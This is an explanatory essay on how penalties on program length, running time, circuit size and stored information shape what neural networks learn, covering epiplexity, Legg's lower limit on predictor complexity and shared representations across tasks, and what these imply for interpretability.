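Zhang and colleagues also tracked a small network as it learned modular division. It first memorised its training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly, a pattern known as grokking. The effective degree rose during memorisation, peaked near the point where the loss on new examples dropped, and then fell. They had switched off weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, so the function became simpler without an explicit penalty on complexity.

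They then added the effective degree to the training loss as a penalty. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on new images from 87.8% to 90.8%. The penalty doesn't always help, because a network may rely on a simple feature that predicts well in training but poorly elsewhere. For instance, a classifier that recognised cows by the green field behind them might have a low effective degree but fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

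The evidence from language models is less encouraging. Urdshals and colleagues use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. Their central measure, the local learning coefficient, reflects how precisely someone must specify the weights to keep the loss low. If many weights can change a lot without affecting the loss, the coefficient is small and a rough description of the weights is enough.

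In a classical model, where every parameter matters separately, the description takes about half the number of parameters times the logarithm of the number of examples. A million parameters and a million examples give about 10 million bits. Urdshals and colleagues prove that a similar formula holds for singular models, with the local learning coefficient in place of half the number of parameters. With a coefficient of 50,000 and the same number of examples, the description would take about a million bits. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true source of the data exactly.

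They tested the idea on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by a set amount. Over much of training, the precision a model needed to stay within that limit rose nearly linearly with its estimated coefficient. Both rose as training went on, so the models became harder to compress as they learned. The coefficient estimates are sensitive to technical settings, but the rounding test doesn't rely on them and also shows complexity rising.

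This is consistent with the grokking result. A network learning modular division can replace a list of memorised answers with one rule, after which there is nothing more to learn. A language model keeps learning more facts and patterns from its training text, and each takes up some of its weights. Whether more training simplifies a network may therefore depend on how much it still has to learn from the task.

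### Simple functions and simple internals

The effective degree is a property of the function a network computes. Zhang and colleagues chose it partly because it doesn't change when someone rewrites the weights without changing the outputs. A network therefore gets the same score as its rebuilt version with a billion cancelling pairs. When the effective degree fell during grokking, the function became smoother, but the fall alone doesn't show that the computation became easier to follow.

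A function's complexity sets a minimum for the complexity of a predictor's internals, because any program that computes a function with high Kolmogorov complexity (K) must be long. A simple function can be computed by a short program, but it doesn't have to be. According to several recent explanations of why networks predict well, including some that Sterkenburg and colleagues examine, training is biased towards functions with low K. Even if this is right, K is the length of the shortest program for the function, and the trained network may be a much longer one.

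Training may also find a function with a short description without finding a tidy way to compute it. Urdshals and colleagues' code gives shorter descriptions to functions that a larger share of the possible weight settings computes. If training favours the same functions because it is more likely to come across them, it would tend to find a typical setting among the many that compute the function, and a typical setting could easily be untidy. The network that gradient descent trained to draw the Picbreeder skull is at least consistent with this, since it drew the right picture in an untidy way.

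## Running time, program length and stored content

"Penalising computation" could mean penalising the number of steps a predictor takes, the size of its circuit, the length of its program or the amount of information its internal variables retain. The penalty inequality limits whichever of these quantities the trainer penalises. It doesn't limit a second quantity if the second can be large while the first is small, which is possible for most pairs.

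### Steps and stored tables

If training penalises the number of steps per prediction, the table of 100 million sums incurs little penalty, because the computer only has to turn the two numbers into an address and read the entry there. A table with a thousand times as many entries would need an address only ten bits longer, so the number of steps would barely change. Penalising steps therefore still allows an enormous amount of stored content, provided that each prediction uses only a little of it.

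Whether a limit on running time also limits how much of a stored table a program can use depends on the machine. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, moves along its tape one cell at a time, so in 1,000 steps it can't read any part of a table more than 1,000 cells from where it started. The examples below assume an ordinary computer, which can jump to any address.

Some large language models have a similar gap between what they store and what they use. A mixture-of-experts model has many of its parameters in groups called experts, and it uses only a few experts for each token (a short piece of text). Mistral's Small 4 model has 128 experts and uses 4 for each token, which allows more than 10 million possible combinations.

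Mistral Large 4, announced in October 2026, is also a mixture-of-experts model, according to Mistral's documentation. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) reports that it has 1.05 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active at a time. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* gives the active number as 52 billion. Either figure is about 5% of the total.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues estimate in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that running a network takes about two operations per parameter per token. On that estimate, Large 4 needs about 98 billion operations per token, while a network that used all 1.05 trillion parameters would need 2.1 trillion. A penalty on the number of steps would be about the same for Large 4 as for an ordinary network of 49 billion parameters, although Large 4 stores 21 times as many.

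The gap between total and active parameters has also widened. The previous model, Large 3, has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active (Mistral, 2025). From Large 3 to Large 4, the total grew by 56% and the active part by only 20%.

According to Lautier, Large 4 takes up about 610 gigabytes even when compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and Mistral recommends four data-centre processors to run it. Developers therefore still have a reason to limit stored content, but a penalty on steps per token doesn't include storage.

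### The length of a circuit

A penalty on circuit size does cover stored content. A circuit must contain every part it might need for any input, so a table entry or an expert adds to the circuit's size even if most inputs never use it.

A limit on circuit size also limits description length. To write down a circuit with s gates and n inputs, we can go through the gates in order and record what each one does and where its two inputs come from. There are 16 possible operations on two bits, so 4 bits are enough to identify the operation. Each of the gate's inputs comes from one of at most s + n places, which takes about log₂(s + n) bits to specify. The whole circuit then takes about

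s × (4 + 2 log₂(s + n)) bits

For large circuits, the number of bits needed to describe the circuit grows in proportion to s log s, where s is the number of gates. In a circuit with 24 inputs and 1,000 gates, a gate's input can come from 1,024 possible places, so each gate takes 24 bits to describe and the whole circuit takes 24,000. A circuit with a million gates takes about 44 million bits.

The adding program's carrying rule needs about 70 gates if the numbers are in binary, and describing those gates takes roughly 1,200 bits. A table of 1.5 billion random bits would almost certainly need at least 28 million gates, because a smaller circuit would be a shorter description of the table, and random bits almost never have a shorter description.

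A limit on description length doesn't limit circuit size in the same way. A program can repeat instructions in a loop, but a circuit has no loops, so it needs a separate copy of the gates for each pass. A program of a few hundred bits that runs its loop a million times may become a circuit with millions of gates.

### Short programs that run for too long

Penalising only a program's length does not limit its running time. A chess program that examines every possible continuation to the end of the game is short and plays perfectly, but no computer could finish the search. Finzi and colleagues contrast this program with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero's network has millions of parameters and plays at a superhuman level with a practical amount of computing.

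They suggest that the same may be true of natural data such as text and images. In principle, a fairly short program could model such data by simulating the basic laws of physics, but this would probably take more computing than any physical observer could have. The shortest program for a function, whose length is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, may therefore be one that nobody can run. This is another reason a trained network may be much longer than the shortest program.

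### Scrambled information

A limit on the information passed from input to representation leaves the form of that information open. Let X be the input, Z the internal variables and f a reversible way of scrambling them. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that processing Z can't add information about X:

I(f(Z); X) ≤ I(Z; X)

Here I(Z; X) is the number of bits that Z carries about X. Since f is reversible, the same inequality applies to unscrambling f(Z), which gives I(Z; X) ≤ I(f(Z); X). The two amounts must therefore be equal, so a limit on information that permits the original variables also permits the scrambled ones. If the receptionist wrote "Mrs Hall, knee, wants Thursday" in a private code, the note would contain just as much information about the call, but the doctor couldn't read it.

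Some scrambling makes a representation harder for people to understand but no harder for tools to use. If a network mixes ten meaningful variables by rotating them, each unit contains a bit of all ten, and a person looking at one unit will see no clear pattern. A linear probe can still recover the original variables, because each one is a weighted sum of the units.

Tools also fail on other kinds of scrambling. Cryptographers rely on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Finzi and colleagues assume that some one-way functions lose no information, and prove that a predictor with realistic computing power still can't recover the original from the scrambled version. A network's read-out has the same difficulty, so training doesn't favour scrambling that leaves variables unusable by the read-out. But the read-out may be able to use variables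 that a person or a simple probe can't.

### Description length under a time limit

Finzi and colleagues combine a charge for program length with a fixed limit on running time. Their definition works as follows.

1. Take a source X that produces strings of n bits. In machine learning, one string is usually a whole data set.
2. Set a step limit T. A program P qualifies as a model if, within T steps, it can calculate the probability of any given string and can also generate strings with those probabilities.
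3. Add the program's length, |P|, to the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with its help, which is the average of log₂(1/P(X)). An outcome that the program gives a probability of 1/8, for example, takes 3 bits.
4. Choose the qualifying program with the lowest total, or the shortest of them if there is a tie.

The lowest total is the time-bounded description length:

MDL_T(X) = min { |P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))] }

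The length of the winning program is the epiplexity, S_T(X). The remainder is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), the part of the data that still looks random to a learner with that much compute.

A string of coin flips has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that gives every string the same probability predicts it as well as any other program. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Epiplexity is high only when a long program saves more bits in encoding the data than the program itself takes to write down.

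The step limit matters most for pseudorandom data. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random key into a long string that no feasible test can distinguish from coin flips. If a generator turns a 256-bit key into a million bits, the Kolmogorov complexity of the output is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator. But a learner with realistic computing power can't do noticeably better than by treating all million bits as random. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for such a learner, the output has nearly maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity.

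Their score has the form R + λC, where R is the total number of bits needed to encode the data, C is the program's length in bits, and λ is 1. If we average the loss over m predictions, λ becomes 1/m. The penalty inequality therefore applies as long as the rival program also meets the step limit. As in structural risk minimisation, more data lowers the effective λ, which makes longer models worthwhile.

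Allowing more steps cannot raise the lowest total, because every program that met the old limit also meets the new one. But the program that now has the lowest total may be longer or shorter than the previous one.

The definition doesn't show that any realistic data has high epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, some sources have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n. This is a weak guarantee, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20. The evidence for larger amounts comes from measurements on trained networks.

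### Estimating it with neural networks

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. They encode a network's training process instead of its weights, because writing down every weight could greatly overstate the program length of a large network trained on little data.

Their simpler estimate, like Yang and colleagues' prequential regret, subtracts the final network's losses from the losses during training. If the loss on four successive batches is 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, and the final network's loss is 2 bits on each, the estimate is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 bits. The estimate is small for random data, on which the loss never falls, and for very simple data, on which it falls almost at once. It isn't a guaranteed upper limit on the network's length, because it subtracts one upper limit from another.

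The more rigorous method uses a teacher network to generate artificial training data for a student network. Anyone who has the student's current state can rebuild its next training example from a short message, and the message gets shorter as the student's predictions get closer to the teacher's. Adding up the lengths of the messages gives the length of a code from which the trained student can be rebuilt. This method usually takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simpler one. The simpler method's estimates are typically several times larger, but the two methods rank data sets by epiplexity in mostly the same order.

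For each computing budget, Finzi and colleagues compare networks of different sizes and training lengths and keep the one with the lowest total description length. The budget covers both training the network and running it on the data, whereas a limit on steps per prediction would not restrict training.

With a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, web text had more epiplexity than chess games or small photographs. The photographs had the most information in total but the least epiplexity, because over 99% of their information, such as exact pixel values, was effectively random.

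Epiplexity usually rises with the computing budget. Using published measurements of how language models improve with size and data, Finzi and colleagues calculate that when computing is scarce, epiplexity grows roughly as the budget to the power 0.19. Ten times as much computing would then make the best model about 55% longer, so for data like this, a tighter computing budget shortens the learned model. With unlimited computing, the size of the data set limits the model's length, and ten times as much data makes the model about five times as long.

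### The Game of Life

The opposite can happen when a very short program predicts the data well but takes too long to run. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three, and all other cells die or stay dead. A person can learn the rule in a minute, but it produces complicated patterns. Some stay still, some repeat, and some, called gliders, move across the grid.

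A predictor with unlimited computing power needs only the rule, which it can apply repeatedly. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, predicting 4,000 steps ahead takes 4 billion cell updates. A predictor with less computing power can learn how objects behave instead. An undisturbed glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so the predictor can calculate almost instantly that it will be 1,000 cells further along the diagonal after 4,000 steps. But the predictor must also store how to recognise each kind of object, how fast it moves and what happens in collisions, which takes far more bits than storing the rule.

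Finzi and colleagues use this idea to define emergence. They compare two learners, one with much less computing power than the other. A system shows emergence if it meets two conditions. For a single step of the system, the lengths of the two learners' best models must differ by no more than a constant. For many steps, the learner with less computing power must need a longer model, and the difference must grow without limit as the system gets larger. They expect this in the Game of Life because larger grids have more kinds of object worth learning, but they haven't proved or measured it. They say a proof is likely to be difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy the patterns.

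Finzi and colleagues took their measurements on simpler systems, in which each cell in a row is updated from its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so each takes only 8 bits to specify. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Rule 15 gave a repetitive pattern with little entropy or epiplexity. Rule 30 gave output that was almost completely random to the models, with high entropy and practically no epiplexity. Rule 54 gave output with both randomness and learnable structure, and the models kept improving as they trained. All three rules are equally short, so the length of the rule that generates the data is a poor guide to the length of the model that a network will learn.

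In a further experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that worked out the rows in between. At low computing budgets, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose with the budget. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and both total description length and epiplexity dropped sharply. The researchers think the step-by-step networks had probably learned to apply the rule itself, while the direct networks had relied on a growing collection of moving patterns and collisions. The drop fits this explanation, but we can't tell from description length alone which patterns a network represents.

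They think this reversal is uncommon, because it requires a short solution that the larger budget can run. For natural data, they expect more computation to reveal more structure at any realistic budget.

A predictor can also need more machinery than the program that generated its data because it has to infer things the program already had. A murder mystery writer can choose the culprit first and then invent the clues, but a reader has to work out the culprit from the clues. Finzi and colleagues tested a simple case with sequences of eight symbols, in which the current symbol determined the probabilities of the next one. They gave the network some of these probabilities and hid the rest, so it had to use the known ones and estimate the others from the sequence. The program that generated the sequences did not have to estimate any. The estimated epiplexity was highest when they hid some of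 the probabilities but not all, because the network then needed both methods.

### Three models of the same data

An invented example shows how a tighter step limit can first lengthen and then shorten the best model. Suppose a learner must make 10,000 one-bit predictions and can choose from three models. The first simulates the system exactly. The second tracks emergent objects and loses 0.1 bit per prediction, as it would if it always gave the right answer a probability of about 93%. The third guesses.

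| Model | Length in bits | Steps per prediction | Total loss in bits | Length plus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact simulator | 200 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 200 |
| Emergent objects | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Guessing | 10 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,010 |

If the limit is at least a million steps per prediction, the simulator is the best model. Between 1,000 and a million steps, the simulator is too slow, and the model of emergent objects is best. Below 1,000 steps, only guessing is possible. As the limit tightens, the length of the best model rises from 200 bits to 5,000, then falls to 10.

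The middle stage depends on having enough data, because the model of emergent objects beats guessing only above about 5,500 predictions. For 5,000 predictions, its total would be 5,500 bits, compared with 5,010 for guessing, so the best length would go straight from 200 bits to 10.

Penalising steps can produce the same sequence of winners as a fixed limit. Suppose the trainer adds one bit to the total for every N steps. The simulator wins if N is above about 1.7 million, the model of emergent objects wins if N is between about 2,500 and 1.7 million, and guessing wins below that. As the penalty rises, the winner's steps per prediction fall from a million to a thousand to one. This is consistent with the earlier proof that raising the penalty on a quantity never increases that quantity in the winner. The proof covers only the quantity whose penalty is rising.

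Weighing time and length together is an older idea. In 2002, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, a way of assigning probabilities to possible data before seeing any. It favours data that short, fast programs can produce. A related measure, due to Leonid Levin, adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the program's length, so doubling the running time adds only one bit. On Levin's scale, the simulator's 10 billion steps add about 33 bits, bringing its total to 233, compared with about 6,023 for the model of emergent objects. A logarithmic penalty is therefore too small to make the learner switch to emergent objects here, although a fixed limit or a penalty for every step can do so.

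### Longer models in familiar terms

The shortest model in this example may not help people most. A person could read the exact simulator and understand its rule, but couldn't predict what it will do after a million steps by working through them by hand. People also have limited computing power, and those who study the Game of Life rely on named objects such as blocks, gliders and guns. If a representation is understandable only when people can use it to predict behaviour, the 5,000-bit model may be more understandable than the 200-bit simulator.

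This gives some support to the hope that limits on computing will make AI systems easier to understand, but by a different route from the four links. Pressure to reduce running time can produce a longer model whose parts happen to match the concepts people use. It could also produce thousands of shortcuts that nobody has a name for, since the score depends only on length, loss and steps.

Measuring how much structure a representation contains doesn't show whether even a simple tool can use it. In *Compositional Objectives*, Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) study a score for training image networks, which other researchers designed as an easily computed approximation to epiplexity. They construct two representations with identical scores. A linear classifier works perfectly on one and does no better than chance on the other.

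Vivekananda and colleagues also found a difference of this kind in trained networks. They trained networks with several objectives on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then tested how well a separate, fixed network could predict each learned representation. The fixed network reduced the prediction error by about 84% for the most predictable representation, but a linear classifier using that representation labelled only 3.3% of new images correctly. For another representation, the error fell by only 19%, but the classifier labelled 7.0% of new images correctly. These accuracies are very low, and the researchers trained only two networks with each objective, so the result is weak evidence about larger systems.

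## The least complexity that broad prediction requires

The penalty inequality gives an upper limit on a predictor's cost. Breadth, the range of different things a predictor must predict well, can also impose a lower limit. For example, Legg (2006) proved in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no simple program can learn to predict every sequence of bits up to a high level of complexity. The theorem concerns a program's length, not its readability, though some people who doubt that powerful AI systems will ever be readable cite it.

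### Learning to predict a sequence

In Legg's setting, a predictor p is a program that takes the first bits of an infinite sequence and outputs 0 or 1 as its prediction of the next bit. It must give an output for every finite string of bits. The sequence must be computable, which means that some program can print it bit by bit. K(ω) is the Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence ω, and K(p) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the function that p computes.

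A predictor learns to predict a sequence x₁x₂x₃… if it eventually stops making mistakes. Formally, there must be some number m such that

p(x₁…xₖ) = xₖ₊₁ for every k ≥ m

The predictor may make its last mistake after a trillion bits, and nobody has to know when that has happened. It also has unlimited time, memory and data. Broad prediction still requires complexity under these generous terms, which makes the result more striking.

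A single sequence may need only a very simple predictor. A predictor that always answers 0 learns any sequence that consists only of zeros from some point on. If a million random bits come before the zeros, the sequence almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, but this predictor still learns it. No computable sequence needs a predictor much more complex than itself, because a predictor can run the program that prints the sequence and predict the next bit from its output.

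### A sequence for every predictor to fail on

No predictor learns every computable sequence. For any predictor p, we can construct one that defeats it.

1. Run p before it has seen any bits, and write down the opposite of its answer as the first bit.
2. Run p on that bit, and write down the opposite of its answer as the second bit.
3. Continue in the same way forever.

Suppose p first predicts 0 and afterwards always predicts the last bit it received. The construction then gives the simple alternating sequence 101010…, and p gets every bit wrong.

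The program that prints this sequence needs only a copy of p and a few instructions for flipping its answers. If those instructions take c bits, then

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c

The constant c is the same for every predictor. Outputting probabilities doesn't improve p much either, because the construction can set the next bit to the value that p gives the lower probability, so that p does no better than guessing.

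The idea is older than Legg's paper. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces it to Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's search for a formal logic of induction. Putnam required a universal method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method can meet both requirements. In his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) describes the elementary results as already well known and claims only the later ones as his own.

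Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in 1964, has a short definition and a strong guarantee, but no program can carry it out exactly. One version takes a weighted average of all computable predictors. Sterkenburg shows that if one of them has a weight of 1/1,024, the average's total loss on any sequence is at most 10 bits more than that predictor's. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) explains a similar guarantee by comparing the learner's total error with the number of bits a teacher would need to state the truth.

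### The lower limit

Since no computable predictor can learn everything, Legg considered predictors that learn every sequence of complexity up to n. Let p be one of them. The flipping construction gives a sequence that p can't learn, so the complexity of that sequence must be greater than n. But it is also at most K(p) + c. Therefore

K(p) > n − c

If n is a million and c is 200, for example, the predictor must be more than 999,800 bits long.

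This would still hold under a looser definition of learning. Because p is wrong at every step of the flipped sequence, even a predictor that had to be right only once on each sequence would need more than n − c bits.

A different reference language changes which sequences count as simple, but it doesn't avoid the limit either. Someone could design a language in which p has a one-bit name, but the flipped sequence would then have a short description too. Complexity measured in two languages differs by at most a constant that is the same for all sequences. But Sterkenburg points out that for one given sequence, a suitable choice of languages can make the difference as large as we like.

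Legg remarks that the theorem extends to measures of complexity that count computing time or memory, provided that flipping one bit adds little to the measure. Suppose a predictor is shorter than n − c bits and takes T steps per bit. Some program of at most n bits then prints the sequence made by flipping its predictions, in barely more than T steps per bit. A predictor that learns every sequence printed by programs of that length and speed must therefore be at least n − c bits long or take more than T steps per bit. Under a measure that counts time, a powerful predictor's complexity can therefore come from its running time instead of its length.

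### A short procedure and one long number

Legg also proved that the lower limit is nearly exact, by describing a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n and is only slightly longer than n bits. The predictor contains h, the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. After seeing k bits, it works as follows.

1. Run all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits.
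2. Discard any whose first k bits differ from the bits seen so far.
3. Take the first remaining program in a fixed order and answer with its next bit. If none remains, give a fixed answer.

The predictor needs h because it can't determine whether a program that has stopped printing will ever print another bit. Suppose n is 3, so that there are 15 programs including the empty one, and h is 5, meaning that 5 of them print forever. With h, the predictor can stop waiting as soon as 5 programs have printed enough bits for the next prediction. Early on, those 5 may include a program that later stops printing, which can cause a mistake. But each such program prints only so many bits, so eventually only the 5 that print forever will have printed enough. After that, further bits of the observed sequence rule out every program that prints a different one.

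When n is 1,000, h takes at most 1,001 bits, plus about 20 bits to mark where the number ends. The instructions are the same length for every n. The theorem also implies that h has no description much shorter than n bits, because such a description would give a predictor smaller than the lower limit.

Almost all of this predictor's complexity is therefore in one number of about 300 decimal digits, and the rest is a procedure that a person can learn in a few minutes. Someone who understands the procedure can usefully predict that it will eventually get any sufficiently simple sequence right. A program with a simple structure can still be highly complex because of what it stores. But a person can't read the stored number like a list of facts, because its individual digits don't mean anything to them.

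Legg proved that any consistent formal system that can express the claim "predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n" cannot prove it for any particular p once n exceeds some threshold. If such proofs existed for arbitrarily large n, a short program could search through all possible proofs, find one for a large n and print the predictor it describes. Apart from fixed code, the program would need only enough bits to state n, which is on the order of log n. The predictor would then have a description far shorter than n bits, contradicting the lower limit. Legg estimates that the threshold is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and language.

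Mathematicians can prove that Legg's predictor works with the right value of h, but beyond the threshold they can't prove that any particular number is that value. The result doesn't rule out proofs of other properties, such as a limit on how long a program takes to answer.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies only to a predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity n. When n is 1,000, there may be up to about 2 × 10³⁰¹ such sequences, and the lower limit doesn't apply to a predictor that misses even one. If the data source rarely or never produces the missed sequence, missing it hardly affects the predictor's generalisation error R.

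The sequences that make long predictors necessary are also very slow to compute. Legg describes a single predictor of fixed length that learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, reaches the kth bit in fewer than 2ᵏ steps. For the hundredth bit, the limit is about 10³⁰ steps. After seeing k bits, the predictor runs every program of up to k bits for 2ᵏ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next bit with the first program that matches the bits seen so far. Its list of programs gets longer as more data arrives, so it needs no stored number like h. Legg concludes that learning in the limit becomes trivial if the sequences have a time limit and the predictor has none.

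But this predictor would soon become too slow to run. After 100 bits, it would need up to about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to give its next answer. Like the chess program that searches every continuation, it is short because it has unlimited computing. The timed version of the theorem still applies to a predictor that must answer about as fast as the programs it predicts, so such a predictor needs about n bits to cover all sequences up to n.

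None of this shows how complex a predictor of our own world must be. A commenter on an essay by Cole Wyeth gives a more direct reason to expect a large one, based on how many facts the world contains. The commenter asks whether an AI system's source code should include the fact that tyres are usually black. If programmers write in all such facts, the code becomes enormous. The code can be short and clear if the system learns the facts instead, but what it learns will still be enormous. Brown and colleagues' results on memorisation make a similar point precise for certain tasks.

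### Does complex mean disordered?

Wyeth (2025) argues in *Glass box learners want to be black box* that learning algorithms can start out simple but tend to get very complicated as they approach optimal performance. He calls the essay intuitive speculation with some mathematical support. One of his examples is the transformer, the usual design for language models. The algorithms for training and running it are fairly simple, but the trained network is not. Wyeth connects this with Legg's theorem by noting that a deployed language model can learn new patterns from its prompt, so the relevant learner is the complicated trained model, not the simple training algorithm.

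Legg's theorem doesn't explain why the trained model is complicated. Suppose a model's input is only the last million bits, and a sequence repeats 1,000,001 zeros followed by a single 1. Near the end of each run of zeros, the input is a million zeros twice in succession, but the next bit is 0 the first time and 1 the second. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input therefore makes a mistake in every cycle. A very short program prints this sequence, so the model meets the theorem's condition only for small values of n, and the theorem implies almost nothing about how large the model must be. Its size needs another explanation, such as the number of facts it stores.

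Wyeth also cites Blum's speedup theorem, which says that some problems have no fastest program, because for any program that solves them there is another that is much faster. One commenter sketches a proof using a problem that requires simulating a long list of programs. A faster solution stores the results of the first few simulations in a table, including which of them never finish, and a still faster one stores more. These solutions get longer as they get faster, but the added length is in the table, much as h gets longer in Legg's predictor while the procedure stays the same.

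Wyeth's most direct argument for unreadability is that a fully compressed object looks like noise, since any remaining pattern would allow more compression. This is correct, but it applies to the shortest version of every program, including one that adds numbers by carrying. Anyone who knows the programming language could still work out what such a short program does. The argument is stronger for very long objects, because full compression removes the repetition, such as headings and recurring names, that people use to find their way around them.

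Ruthenis wants to build a world model that people can read, and he expects compression to help find it. A commenter on his research agenda doubted that such a model could be both powerful and interpretable, and cited Legg's theorem as showing that greater capability directly requires greater complexity. Ruthenis replied that high Kolmogorov complexity doesn't make something a mess. Wikipedia contains far more than anyone can keep in mind, but readers can go straight to the article they need. He thinks the world can likewise be divided into small modules that people can understand separately.

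The commenter claims more than the theorem proves, because a predictor can become more capable on the sequences that matter in practice without covering every sequence up to a higher n. Even when a predictor must be complex, Legg's construction shows that its procedure can be short and orderly, which supports Ruthenis's reply.

Ruthenis shows that a complex model could be orderly, but not that training would make it so. Wikipedia is easy to navigate because people organised it for readers. Even a model made of small modules may be hard to understand, since simple parts can combine to behave in complicated ways, as the cells in the Game of Life do.

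Wikipedia also illustrates Wyeth's point about compression. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* describes a contest to pack a gigabyte of Wikipedia into as few bytes as possible, including the program that unpacks it. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set a record of 110,793,128 bytes in September 2024, about a ninth of the length of the readable text. A penalty on length alone would favour the packed version, which nobody can read. Adding a penalty on running time might change that, because their program uses nearly all of the 50 hours the rules allow, which is too slow for a predictor that often needs to look up a single fact.

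## Why predicting many things favours shared parts

Wikipedia explains photosynthesis in one article, and many articles on plants and algae link to it instead of explaining it again. Penalising cost can favour the same arrangement when a predictor has many tasks, because a part that several tasks use is counted only once.

Suppose a predictor has T tasks. If each task has its own machinery of cost c, the total is Tc. The alternative is one shared representation of cost s and a small read-out of cost h for each task, for a total of s + Th. Sharing is cheaper when

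s + Th < Tc, which means T > s / (c − h)

provided that h is less than c. With c = 100, h = 20 and s = 600, the threshold is 600/80 = 7.5, so sharing wins from the eighth task.

| Tasks | Separate predictors | Shared representation and read-outs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **100** | 620 |
| 7 | **700** | 740 |
| 8 | 800 | **760** |
| 100 | 10,000 | **2,600** |

Although sharing makes the total smaller here, the shared representation is six times as large as any of the separate predictors. Someone who wants to understand all 100 tasks has about a quarter as much to read, but a reader interested in only one task may have to read 620 units instead of 100, unless they can tell which parts of the shared representation that task uses.

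The table assumes that both arrangements predict equally well. If sharing adds d to the loss on every task, it has the lower total only when

T × (λ(c − h) − d) > λs

At λ = 0.001, using the shared representation lowers each task's penalty by 0.08. If sharing also adds 0.04 to each task's loss, it becomes the better option at 16 tasks instead of 8. If it adds 0.08 or more, sharing is never better, however many tasks there are. Having more tasks therefore favours sharing only among tasks that can use the same representation without losing much accuracy.

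### When a feature is worth its cost

The same reasoning applies to a single feature, meaning one internal variable that the read-outs can use. Let k be the feature's cost and gₜ the amount by which it lowers the loss on task t. Including it lowers the penalised total if

g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T > λk

Suppose a town council predicts river levels, road accidents, pollen counts and train delays. If each feature has a cost of 200 and λ = 0.001, the predictor keeps a feature only if it lowers the four losses by more than 0.2 in total. Recent rainfall lowers each loss by 0.06, which would be too little for one task, but the total is 0.24, so the predictor keeps it. It also keeps the football fixture list, which lowers only the loss on train delays, but by 0.3. Wind direction lowers each loss by 0.01, or 0.04 in total, so the predictor leaves it out.

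If the council adds more tasks on which wind direction helps equally, the predictor includes that feature at the 21st task. Predicting more things therefore favours widely useful features, but it also brings in features that a narrower predictor would leave out. Adding tasks doesn't remove the fixture list, because a new task can't reduce the 0.3 that the list already saves.

This changes if the objective averages the losses instead of adding them, as language-model training usually does across tokens. With four tasks, averaging the losses and dividing λ by four leaves the predictor's choices unchanged, and a feature must lower the average loss by more than 0.05 to be included. If the council then adds 96 tasks unrelated to football, the fixture list's average gain falls from 0.075 to 0.003, and the predictor drops it. Wind direction still has an average gain of 0.01, however many tasks it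 helps with, so the predictor never includes it. Adding tasks therefore tends to enlarge the representation when losses are summed, but mainly changes which features it contains when losses are averaged and λ is fixed.

A feature's gain also depends on what else is in the representation. A second rain gauge beside the first adds almost nothing. Other features are useful only together. If half the places are in each hemisphere, neither the month nor the hemisphere alone helps predict whether it is summer or winter somewhere, but the two together determine the answer. The rule can therefore show that adding or removing one feature would improve a representation, but a representation that no such change would improve may still not be the best one.

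### Learning from similar tasks

Sharing can also save training data. Baxter (1994), in *Learning Internal Representations*, argued that a single task usually contains too little information for a learner to predict new cases well, and that similar tasks can supply the rest. In his theory, the learner's environment is a probability distribution over the tasks it might face. The learner sees examples from several of these tasks and looks for one representation that suits them all.

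His main illustration is handwriting. The ideal representation for recognising the digit 1 would output "yes" for every image of a 1 and "no" for everything else. A learner with this representation would need only one example, but the representation would be useless for recognising a 2. A representation that also works for other digits, letters and Japanese characters has to capture something common to written characters, and examples of any single character don't contain enough information to find it.

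Baxter proved that, under certain conditions, learning a representation for n tasks together reduces the number of examples needed from each task by a factor of n. He also bounded the number of tasks and examples a learner needs for the representation to work well on new tasks from the same environment.

The earlier numbers show roughly why the full reduction requires special circumstances. Suppose the number of examples needed is proportional to the amount of machinery learned. A single task would have to supply enough examples for all 620 units. With ten tasks, each has to supply enough for its own read-out and a tenth of the shared representation, a total of 80 units, which is nearly eight times fewer. With 100 tasks, each has to supply enough for 26 units, about 24 times fewer. With n tasks, the saving is close to a factor of n only while each read-out is small compared with each task's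 portion of the shared representation.

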